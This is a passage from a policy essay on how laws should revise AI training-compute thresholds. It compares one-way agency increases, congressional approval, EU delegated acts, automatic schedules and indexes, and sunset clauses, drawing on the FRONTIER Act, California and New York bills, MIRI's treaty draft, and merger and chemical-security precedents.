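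### Why a legislator might still want it

The best argument for the one-way rule is that lawmakers know what they are voting for, because an official can't later turn a modest law into a sweeping one by rule. Under section 3(f), a training run that is exempt when the Act passes stays exempt unless Congress changes the law. A member who finds a threshold of 10^26 tolerable can vote yes without worrying that a future official will lower it.

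A threshold that only Congress can lower is useful to small developers. A startup that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP can tell its investors that the Act won't apply. If Congress begins to reconsider, the startup will have months or years of notice in which to lobby. If the regulator could lower the threshold too, the startup would also have to follow agency dockets, and unlike large companies, most startups don't have lawyers to do that.

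The limit also reduces the harm a hostile official can do, because an Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to catch a particular small lab. The official could still raise it just far enough to exempt a favoured lab, though that lab's larger competitors would have strong reason to object.

Most routine changes to the threshold may be increases. Ordinary models keep getting bigger, so a fixed threshold soon covers mid-sized firms. If these firms prove harmless, someone has to raise the threshold every few years to release them, and an agency can do this more easily than Congress. Lowering the threshold is a weightier decision because it subjects new developers to penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and legislators could reasonably want to make that decision themselves.

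These are good arguments, but the protection they describe is more limited than it seems. The developer's exemption holds only for training runs of a given size, and developers' runs grow. A startup that used 5 × 10^25 operations this year and doubles its runs annually will cross 10^26 by its second doubling, even if the rule doesn't change. The power to raise the threshold, which both designs include, is then its protection.

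### The objection that the dial turns the wrong way

Critics, including the Canary Institute, say the official should be able to lower the threshold, since falling compute requirements are the main reason it is expected to become wrong. These critics support the bill. Daniel Parshall, the institute's founder, praised it in a July release from Trahan's office, carried by Capitol Releases. So did Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI developers, who called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements.

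The objection is strongest against the small-developer argument. The Act's heavy duties already depend on revenue and spending. If the compute threshold fell to 2 × 10^25, a startup with $20 million in revenue would owe a transparency report when it deployed a new model and a report when something went badly wrong. It could also face an emergency order. It would not need a framework, an annual audit or a licensed verifier. Given the penalties, this is a real burden for a small firm, but it is far less than the word "regulated" suggests.

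Large companies also gain from the gap. The Act requires a large developer's safety framework to cover each of its *frontier* models. If better methods let a leading lab build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the framework would not have to cover that model, even though the lab is already registered and audited. Congress could close this part of the gap by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold only for developers who already meet the revenue and spending tests, which would not affect startups. The arguments for the one-way rule give no reason to oppose this change.

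An official who can only raise the threshold will be lobbied mostly by people who want it raised, because nobody else has anything to gain from a meeting. The clause reinforces this by requiring the official to weigh how a change would affect the companies subject to sections 5 and 6, which cover licensed verifiers and how the tiers stack. It doesn't list small developers, whose interests are the best reason for the rule.

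The 180-day delay is the oddest part, because a waiting period protects people from sudden new duties and a rule that only raises a threshold creates none. Here the delay can only postpone relief. It reads like a safeguard written for a power to move the threshold in either direction. Perhaps an earlier version included that power, or perhaps the drafters used a standard clause.

The Act already contains much of what a developer would ask for if the threshold could fall: a public comment period, six months' notice and no effect on past obligations. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" in the grant of power, and "an increase" with "a change" in the review, would turn section 3(f) into a two-way clause with better protections than the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill offers. A legislator who still worried about a sweeping cut could cap the size of each reduction. I think this is the better clause.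 Its main drawback is losing the promise that coverage can never exceed what Congress voted for. Whether that promise is worth the gap in coverage depends on how quickly Congress would act when the threshold needed to fall.

State law could have been a backstop, but the July bill weakens it. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's office, the section is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If the federal threshold became too high, a state that wanted to cover models at 10^25 would face a lawsuit. The state could argue that a model below the federal threshold isn't "frontier AI", but the bar protects "AI developers", a wider group than frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier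 AI Goes Federal* reported that the June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, but the summary of the July bill mentions no end date.

### Trahan's revision of November 2026

Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. On 19 November 2026 she released a new section-by-section summary and said the full text would follow, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished.

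The main reported change is "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Neither report mentions a change to the threshold clause. Until Trahan publishes the bill text, the July wording is the only version of section 3(f) available to analyse.

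Floor preemption would make the one-way rule less harmful even if section 3(f) stayed as it is. California could set its own threshold at 10^25 and cover models the federal threshold misses, provided that a lower threshold counts as "more protective", which it plainly should. The burden would fall on small developers, who would again have to watch state legislatures, a strange result for a clause designed to give them one predictable number.

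The politics may also favour changing the clause. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revisions, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses in November. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce a new one anyway.

### Leaving the number to lawmakers

In other designs, an official proposes a threshold and the legislature has some part in deciding whether it takes effect. The most important difference among these designs is what happens if lawmakers do nothing, as they usually will.

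| Law or bill | Who starts a change | If lawmakers do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, 2026) | Under Secretary of Commerce, for increases only | The increase takes effect |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (Senate, 2025) | Secretary of Energy | The old line stands |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The new line takes effect |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Government Operations Agency | The new line takes effect |
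| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Department of Technology, by recommendation | The old line stands |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

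A joint resolution passes in the same way as a bill, so unless Congress writes special rules for it, opponents in the Senate can usually hold it up until 60 senators vote to end debate. Compared with the ordinary way of changing a law, the procedure gives Congress a specific number, backed by an agency's evidence, to approve or reject. That is easier to pass than a change lawmakers must draft from scratch. The Secretary can propose raising or lowering the threshold under the same rules.

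The drawback is that relief also requires Congress. If 40 harmless models cross 10^26, the Secretary can't exempt them without a vote. The FRONTIER Act is better here, and the two designs would combine well. An agency could raise the threshold by rule and propose reductions to Congress for approval. Congress could also commit to a prompt vote, as it did for trade agreements under "fast track" laws, which set a deadline for the vote and allowed no amendments. A compute threshold is much simpler to vote on than a trade agreement, but I don't know whether enough members would care to use the procedure.

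### The European version

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, change the compute threshold in either direction. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for what the law calls systemic risk. Under Article 51(3), the Commission amends this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It does so by delegated act, which allows it to change technical parts of a law without going through the full legislative process.

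Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Each has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, at least 361 of 720, so absences count in the Commission's favour. If neither body objects, the new threshold becomes law. Neither can substitute its own number, but either can revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time.

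Supporters of reserved powers should find the EU procedure attractive, because either Parliament or the Council can block a Commission change without the other's agreement. In the US, stopping an agency rule through Congress takes both houses and, in practice, the president. The weakness of the EU procedure is that Parliament can't amend the Commission's act. If it agrees that the threshold should fall but thinks the Commission has lowered it too far, it has to reject the whole act and wait for another.

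The Commission had not used the power by July 2025, when it published its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models and kept the threshold at 10^25. This is little evidence of whether it will, because the duties began only in August 2025 and there had been nothing to correct. The Erben and Negele study shows that the Commission had at least been paying for advice on how to count compute.

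The European threshold also matters less than an American one would, because the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and it considers factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong there. I would most like American drafters to copy this part of the European design. If one model at 10^24 proves dangerous, the Commission can designate that model and leave others of its size alone. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary can neither lower the threshold nor designate the model.

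### What California did twice

California's legislature has tried both delegation and advice. Both chambers passed the first attempt, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The enrolled bill initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to set the compute figure by regulation and update it every year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation before it took effect. If the agency missed the date, the original figure would stay in force until it acted. Commentators disagree about the bill, and Arnold and Bernardo wrote that the final draft had no updating mechanism beyond an adjustment for inflation, although the enrolled version includes these annual updates.

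Arnold and Bernardo's description does fit the dollar figure, which the agency could not change and which would have risen only with inflation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run at the compute line already cost less than $100 million. Cutting the line to 10^25 would have caught no new models, because smaller runs cost even less and a model had to meet both thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo were therefore wrong about the text but nearly right about its effect. The agency could have usefully raised the compute line, but the power to lower it would have been almost no use. The FRONTIER Act openly leaves that power out.

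SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 figure but gives no official the power to change it. From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must assess the evidence every year and report to the legislature on whether and how to update the definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it, a sensible requirement that the federal bill lacks.

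An annual recommendation is formally the weakest of these powers. But California's legislature sits for most of every year and passes hundreds of bills each session, so a one-line amendment has a fair chance there. I expect SB 53's approach to work tolerably well in California and badly at the federal level, because Congress would be much less likely to act on the same report. The department's first reports will begin to test the prediction about California.

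New York offers some evidence that a state can rewrite a coverage rule quickly. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on compute. Governor Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the spending test with one based on revenue but kept the 10^26 threshold. The revision took less than a year, but lawmakers agreed to it while the bill still needed the governor's signature, and it was finished before the law took effect. A request in 2031 to change 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 would have no such deadline.

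## The case for a line that moves automatically

A statute can include a formula for revising its compute threshold. Congress votes on the formula once, and the threshold then changes automatically on set dates or in set circumstances unless somebody stops it. Supporters think that officials would otherwise move the threshold too late, or that companies would talk them out of moving it.

Both worries concern what happens when nobody acts. With a fixed threshold, delay helps developers, so a company that likes the current number only has to ask for another study or a longer comment period. If the threshold falls automatically, that company has to persuade Congress to pass a law stopping it, which is a slow and public process. Developers get predictability in return, since a startup can work out today what a scheduled threshold will be in 2030.

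### Writing the rule down

Drafters can make a threshold move by a schedule, an index or a trigger.

- **Schedule:** the statute cuts the line by a fixed percentage each year. If the line starts at L and the annual cut is r, it stands at L × (1 − r)^t after t years. A line of 10^26 FLOP that halves annually reaches 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. To keep pace with methods that improve by a factor of g each year, r has to equal 1 − 1/g, so threefold improvement calls for a cut of two thirds.
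- **Index:** the line is L / E, where E measures how far the compute needed for some reference ability has fallen since the law took effect. If that ability took 10^26 FLOP at the start and takes 4 × 10^25 now, E is 2.5 and the line moves to 4 × 10^25. If progress stalls, so does the line.
- **Trigger:** the line moves to a stated value when a stated event occurs. A law might provide that if any model below the line scores 80% on a listed test of help with biological weapons, the line drops to half that model's training compute.

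A schedule needs no measurement after the law passes, but it doesn't adjust to unexpected advances. It suits steady improvement in methods. Heim and Koessler do describe efficiency gains as gradually eroding the link between compute and ability, but progress has been less smooth than that. The transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, use in their proposal. They count that as roughly two years of ordinary progress. An index would have reflected the jump at the next measurement, but a schedule would not have.

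A trigger has a different weakness because somebody has to notice the event. Developers below the line file little or nothing, so the government might never learn that a small model had passed the test. If it did learn, the model would already exist and might be on sale. A trigger therefore works only if someone tests some models below the line.

Moving a limit automatically is different from enforcing it automatically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) discusses thresholds that would set off a pause in AI development, with authorised people or automated mechanisms controlling data centres that exceed them. Such a threshold may stay fixed even when the response to crossing it is automatic. The two could work together, because if chips need regular permission to keep computing, whoever grants that permission can apply a lower limit within days.

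### A ceiling that is supposed to fall

The best-known call for a compute threshold that falls over time is Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in *TIME*. An open letter had just asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, which Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on the compute anyone could use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms, and it would also apply to them and their armed forces.

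Yudkowsky proposed a simple downward ratchet, giving the direction and the reason but no rate, no measure of efficiency, and no body to lower the threshold. His proposal could be read as asking for either a schedule or an index. He didn't ask for limits on efficiency research in that passage, although shutting down the large computing clusters, which he also wanted, would have slowed much of it.

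Others tried to turn the idea into legal text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Anthony Aguirre (2023), a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks, backed by security features in the chips. He worked out the numbers for these limits in a longer 2025 essay.

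*Keep the Future Human* proposes, in its chapter "How to not build AGI", a training cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP, more than anyone had used at the time, and is "adjustable as appropriate". Its appendixes describe how the cap would change. A new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would agree limits with its member countries, and those limits would then have legal force in each of them. The agency could lower the cap if better algorithms made that necessary, or raise it if that were safe and advisable. The example given of enough safety is a provable guarantee, which no developer can offer today, so in practice the cap would only fall.

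Aguirre's plan doesn't restrict research into efficient training. He considers it an advantage that a limit on hardware leaves developers free to write whatever software they like. But under his definition of training compute, a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so the agency has one less reason to lower the cap.

In a note, he cites a finding that the compute needed to reach a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same path, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He expects that regulators may then need to tighten the cap, or to drop compute as the measure and judge models by their risks and abilities instead.

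*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London advocacy group ControlAI, takes a more centralised approach. Aguirre, who also endorses that plan, describes it as sending all frontier development through a single international entity, with flat prohibitions where he would use graduated rules. To guard against lobbying, ControlAI wants the national regulators who run the licensing system to be adequately independent of politicians. Those regulators would also monitor and limit AI systems that improve themselves. This matters for the compute line because self-improvement is one way that training could become much more efficient.

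### MIRI's draft, and the attempt to stop the line from needing to move

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most detailed text. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Existing models could get further training up to 10^23 FLOP.

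Under the draft, the Director-General, who heads its technical body, can change these thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

Suppose tests show that new methods have made models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the ban threshold to 3 × 10^23. On day 31 the threshold returns to 10^24 unless Washington and Beijing both agree to keep the lower one. The need for consensus does protect against pressure to relax the rules, as Scher and colleagues say, but it blocks lasting reductions just as firmly as increases. Under the draft, as under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the old number stays in force if politicians do nothing.

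The drafters also need to settle two details. The clause doesn't stop the Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change every 30 days, though the Council could recall a Director-General who tried it. The article on revision lets the technical body's ordinary changes stand unless a Council member vetoes them, which would make a routine reduction easier to keep than an urgent one.

Under the draft, the technical body can test any model trained within the limits, and the results inform decisions about whether to revise the thresholds. Because it sees models that use 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP before and after training, it can notice if small models become dangerous. A review conference would also meet every three years.

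The MIRI team would respond to falling compute requirements mainly by slowing the fall. Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed to build highly capable general-purpose systems. It also covers methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites and the design of more efficient AI chips. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and track where former AI researchers work, whom the team estimates to number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

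Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, one of several widely differing estimates. The largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored would then shrink at the same rate, until governments had to monitor home computers. They doubt this could be done and think it would be wrong to try. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as necessary to keep a compute limit meaningful.

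A licensing law for commercial AI could hardly copy Article VIII, because Congress would be telling companies and universities not to publish or even pursue better training methods, and American courts strongly protect scientific publication. If drafters leave efficiency research alone, they have to accept a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve.

Yudkowsky, Aguirre and the MIRI team all expect the compute threshold to need lowering, but none of them wrote a formula for it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* helps explain why. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and scaling laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. The team therefore set its threshold well below the frontier, to leave room for the progress they expect in the one to two years before such an agreement could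 take effect. They add that better predictions might become possible if research restrictions worked. An index would therefore be easiest to calculate once efficiency had stopped improving, when it would no longer be needed.

### The export rule that was built to rise

The US government once wrote a compute line that could move upwards without a new decision. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Along with many controls on chips, it required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private.

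The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one, because a licence achieves little when a foreign buyer can download something just as good. Measured by training compute, the threshold was in effect 10^26 operations or the compute used to train the largest open-weight model, whichever was higher. If a developer had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a rival's closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled.

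The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying with most of it. By outside estimates, no open-weight model had reached 10^26 by then, so the threshold never moved.

The reason the rule's line rose doesn't apply to licensing. Export controls try to keep a technology from particular buyers, so they lose their purpose once everyone has it. A licensing law tries to stop people from building or releasing something dangerous. Officials may reasonably worry less about a model that adds nothing to one already published, as the FRONTIER Act's "not publicly available" test allows, but not about a more capable model that uses the same compute.

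The choice of trigger also matters. Under the rule, any company with enough money, in any country, could have raised the American line by publishing one large model, even an inefficient one. A closed developer who got far more ability out of 9 × 10^25 operations would have stayed exempt, because the rule had no way to lower the line.

### What merger law has that AI lacks

American merger law has an automatic threshold that works. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before completing large mergers. Congress set the basic size at $15 million and didn't change it for 24 years, while inflation and growth brought ever smaller deals under the law. In 2000 Congress raised the figure to $50 million and required annual adjustments starting a few years later.

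The formula multiplies $50 million by the current gross national product (GNP, the total income of a country's residents) and divides by the GNP for fiscal year 2003. The Federal Trade Commission calculates and publishes the result each January, and for 2025 it was $126.4 million. The Commission has no discretion over the result, so when the threshold fell from $94 million to $92 million in 2021, after the pandemic had shrunk the economy, nobody had to defend the reduction.

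This works because the government already had the index. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates GNP for many other purposes, using published methods and a fixed timetable, and no merging company can noticeably change the figure.

No government publishes a comparable measure of algorithmic efficiency. To produce one, an agency would have to choose a capability to track and a test for it. Each year, it would then have to find out how little compute it takes to train a model that passes, either by training models itself or by getting the figures from developers, who guard their methods. Once most models got nearly everything right, the test could no longer measure improvement, and the agency would have to connect a new test to the old series.

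Independent researchers publish estimates, and the threefold figure in the MIRI draft comes from one of them. The MIRI team says newer data appear to show a much faster trend. Researchers can tolerate such disagreement, but a legal threshold needs one number that a court will accept.

Parts of an index could be built fairly soon. Aguirre wants a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to define exactly how developers count training compute, and to have developers report it for all models above 10^25 FLOP. That would standardise the measurement of compute but not of ability. The MIRI draft's technical body would be better placed to build an index, since it would see the code and data for every declared run above 10^22 FLOP and could test the finished models. A licensing agency would have much of the same information if it required monthly tests from registered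 developers, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill proposed, but only about developers above its line.

### A wrong rate written into law

A schedule works well only if its rate is close to the actual rate of algorithmic improvement. Suppose a law cuts the line by two thirds each year because Congress expects methods to become three times as efficient, but their efficiency only doubles. After five years, the line has fallen by a factor of 243, while the compute needed for the dangerous ability has fallen by a factor of 32. The line is about 7.6 times too low and covers models that need no attention. If methods instead improve fivefold a year, the line ends up about 13 times too high.

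Supporters of a schedule can reply that a fixed line amounts to a schedule with a rate of zero. In the same two cases, a fixed line would be 32 times and more than 3,000 times too high. Measured as a ratio, a schedule that assumes threefold annual improvement stays closer to the right number than a fixed line as long as methods improve by more than about 1.7 times a year (the square root of three). Drafters who feared covering too much could choose a rate below the best estimate and still do better than no adjustment.

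That reply depends on the line having started in the right place. A fixed line that starts a hundred times too low becomes more accurate as methods improve, but one that falls as fast as methods improve would stay a hundred times too low. Drafters who want a falling schedule should therefore start from the highest figure they can defend, roughly the reverse of the MIRI approach of starting low and staying there. A low start with a fast schedule would regulate many harmless models.

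### When the line reaches ordinary computers

A threshold that keeps falling eventually covers people it was never meant to cover. If it started at 10^26 FLOP and fell by two thirds a year for five years, a training run at the threshold would then cost under $300,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

The MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Those chips would need about two years to reach the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the team thinks an attempt that long would be impractical and might be detected. If the limit fell threefold a year for four years, the same chips could reach it in nine days. To keep the two-year delay, governments would have to monitor anything faster than a fifth of one H100, which a couple of expensive gaming cards can match. The team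 also thinks inspectors could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

Drafters could set a floor that the line can't fall below without a new law. A floor of 10^24, for example, would protect most academic work. But once the line reached the floor, it would stop tracking the dangerous ability, and Congress would have to regulate models by what they can do. Aguirre accepts this and values a compute cap as a way to gain time.

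A compute-based law may not work for much longer than a falling line takes to reach its floor. If the dangerous ability becomes available on a few gaming cards, a fixed line at 10^26 will have failed to catch it years earlier. A falling line is better because it reaches its floor on a known date, so lawmakers can prepare.

### Gaming the index

An index gives companies a reason to influence what it measures. If the agency calculates efficiency from published research, a developer just below the line gains by keeping its best methods secret, because publishing them would lower the line enough to cover its next model. A large company that already holds a licence could gain by publishing an efficient method, since the lower line could bring smaller rivals under the law.

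Compute thresholds of every kind already push developers towards efficiency. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes this point by comparing them with banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Banks want to grow, so they have a reason to accept crossing a threshold. Companies want to reduce their compute costs anyway, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. An indexed threshold would fall further as efficiency improved, so a developer that cut its compute to stay under this year's threshold might find that next year's was lower too. The index would be working as intended, but critics would see a law that punishes thrift, and small developers might agree.

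The usual way to protect the index from manipulation is to keep companies away from the data, for instance by having government staff run the measurements on their own computers with methods they collect confidentially. But this makes the result harder to check. A schedule avoids the problem because no developer's conduct can change it.

### Who corrects a mistake

With a purely automatic rule, nobody has the job of noticing that it has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission must adjust its merger filing thresholds with GNP, even in a year when it thinks GNP is a poor guide. That hardly matters for merger filings, because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork or a few unexamined deals. But a compute threshold that drifted ten times too high could exempt the models the law is meant to cover, even if every official followed the formula.

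Legislators may not leave the formula alone either. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula called the sustainable growth rate to limit Medicare payments to doctors. From 2003 it required cuts that doctors opposed, and Congress passed 17 temporary laws to prevent them before abolishing the formula in 2015. AI companies would have the same motive to seek a delay each time the line was about to fall, and a small amendment to a budget bill would be enough to grant one.

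Congress kept blocking the Medicare cuts partly because years of postponement had let them accumulate until they were too large to impose. Small annual cuts to a compute threshold, by contrast, would affect few companies at a time, and most of those companies would face only registration and testing requirements if the law reserved its heavier duties for higher thresholds. Each cut would meet much stronger resistance if a single threshold determined who needs a permit.

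Supporters can also allow some discretion and keep the main advantage of automation. The statute would lower the threshold on a set date each year, but a named official could skip or shrink a cut by publishing evidence that the lower threshold would cover models posing little risk. The official could also make a larger cut after a sudden advance, within a limit set by Congress. Lobbyists would again have one person to pressure, but that person would have to act, and give reasons, to keep the threshold from falling.

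## The case for rules that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law, rule or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Supporters of the current rule therefore have to act to keep it, whereas under an automatic formula, opponents of a falling threshold have to act to stop it. If the supporters fail to get a renewal, what happens next depends on what the clause covers.

| What expires | What the law falls back to |
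|---|---|
| The whole licensing regime | No federal rule |
| A threshold that an agency has changed | The original number in the statute |
| The statute's own threshold | Whatever substitute the drafters named |
| The regulator's power to change the threshold | The latest number, frozen until lawmakers change it |

If a statute's own threshold expires and the statute names no substitute, the effect may not be what the drafters intended. Suppose a bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If only the words about compute expired, every general-purpose model would count as a frontier model. If the whole definition expired, none would. Drafters could choose the stricter result on purpose, to give developers a reason to ask Congress for a new number.

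### Why set an end date

Nobody knows what the right threshold will be in 2031, or whether training compute will still be the right measure. The Erben and Negele study for the European Commission found that the link between training compute and ability was already weakening. An agency with a revision power can lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, but it usually can't replace compute with a different measure. Lawmakers can, and an expiry date gives them a reason to reopen the law.

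There is some evidence that an expiry date leads legislators to review a law, even if they then put off changing it. The Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge chemical companies fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act was due to expire in 2026. As the deadline approached, the House and Senate held five hearings on problems with the Act, and committees in both chambers released drafts with substantive changes, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026). At a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), one speaker called reauthorization Congress's opportunity to fix problems in a law. But in September Congress extended the fee power only to 11 December, in a stopgap spending law, and postponed the amendments because elections were near, as the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA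 Fee Authority* (2026) reports.

An expiry date also lets a bad rule lapse without a repeal. Suppose a threshold protects three large labs from smaller rivals. If an agency controls the threshold, the rivals have to persuade officials who may already be too close to the labs. With a sunset clause, they only have to block the threshold's renewal, which 41 senators can usually do.

Sceptics may also accept a temporary regime when they would reject a permanent one. In 2020 Congress had to renew the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a federal security programme for sites that hold dangerous chemicals. Senator Ron Johnson had criticised the programme and wanted more voluntary efforts, while colleagues on his committee wanted to extend it for seven years. He agreed to three, and the Senate passed the extension by unanimous consent, according to *Senate Passes Three-Year CFATS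 Reauthorization* by ILTA, a trade association that supported the programme.

The best-known advocates of expiry dates for technology laws want less regulation. One of them, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, argued in *Forbes* in 2012 that every new technology law should expire within about two years, since lawmakers could re-enact any that still made sense. But Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who want safety duties for AI developers, used a similar mechanism in June 2026.

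### Three years in the Great American AI Act draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, put a three-year limit on nearly all of its safety rules. The limit covered the transparency duties, the outside audits, the Commerce Department's power to write transparency regulations, and the legal basis of the federal centre that would run the system. The 10^26 definition had no end date of its own, but it would have bound nobody once the duties lapsed. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two sponsors had written in Bloomberg Law that AI policy should be "built to last".

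Three years is a short term, since developers would have had the first year to write their safety frameworks and hire auditors. With audits every six months after that, Congress would have seen about four rounds of results before deciding whether to renew.

The limit also covered the draft's preemption of state law. For three years no state could have enforced a law specifically regulating the development of AI models. DLA Piper thought this could displace the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* that state laws on the use of AI would have survived. If Congress had then done nothing, the states could have enforced their development laws again, and large developers would have faced several state regimes at once. That gives companies that want one national rule a reason to support renewal.

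Their support helps safety only if Congress renews the whole package. Under the draft, a later Congress could have extended preemption alone, leaving developers with neither federal nor state duties. One more sentence making preemption last only as long as the federal duties would have prevented that.

Legislators can bargain over the length of such a limit. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws. Two senators tried to save it by cutting it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

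The draft also shows how a power can lapse by accident. The regulation-writing power and the transparency duties had separate expiry clauses with the same date. If Congress had renewed the duties but overlooked the power, developers would have had to follow regulations that nobody could update.

### Five years in the EU, renewed by silence

The EU's AI Act puts a time limit on the power to change the compute threshold, but not on the threshold itself. Article 97 lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end.

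The Commission's power to change the threshold renews every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas under a true sunset clause it would lapse unless they renewed it. If either objected, the threshold would stay at 10^25, or at whatever figure the Commission had set by then, until the EU passed new legislation. A frozen threshold would do less harm in the EU than in the US, because the Commission could still designate dangerous models below it one by one. Parliament and the Council can also revoke the power at any time, so the five-year limit mainly adds a compulsory report.

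### The chemical programme that Congress let lapse

The chemical programme ended in July 2023, when the three years that Senator Johnson accepted ran out. It worked much like a tiered licensing law for AI. A site that held any of more than 300 listed chemicals at or above a set quantity had to file a survey. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the surveys to identify high-risk sites, which then had to follow an approved security plan and admit inspectors. It screened more than 40,000 sites and classed 3,200 as high-risk. The quantity threshold was an initial filter, the role that Heim and Koessler give to training compute.

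Congress had extended the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme four times, according to a Senate floor statement archived by Vote Smart. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House voted 409 to 1 in 2023 for two more years, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill on 26 July, two days before the programme ended. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, made the objection.

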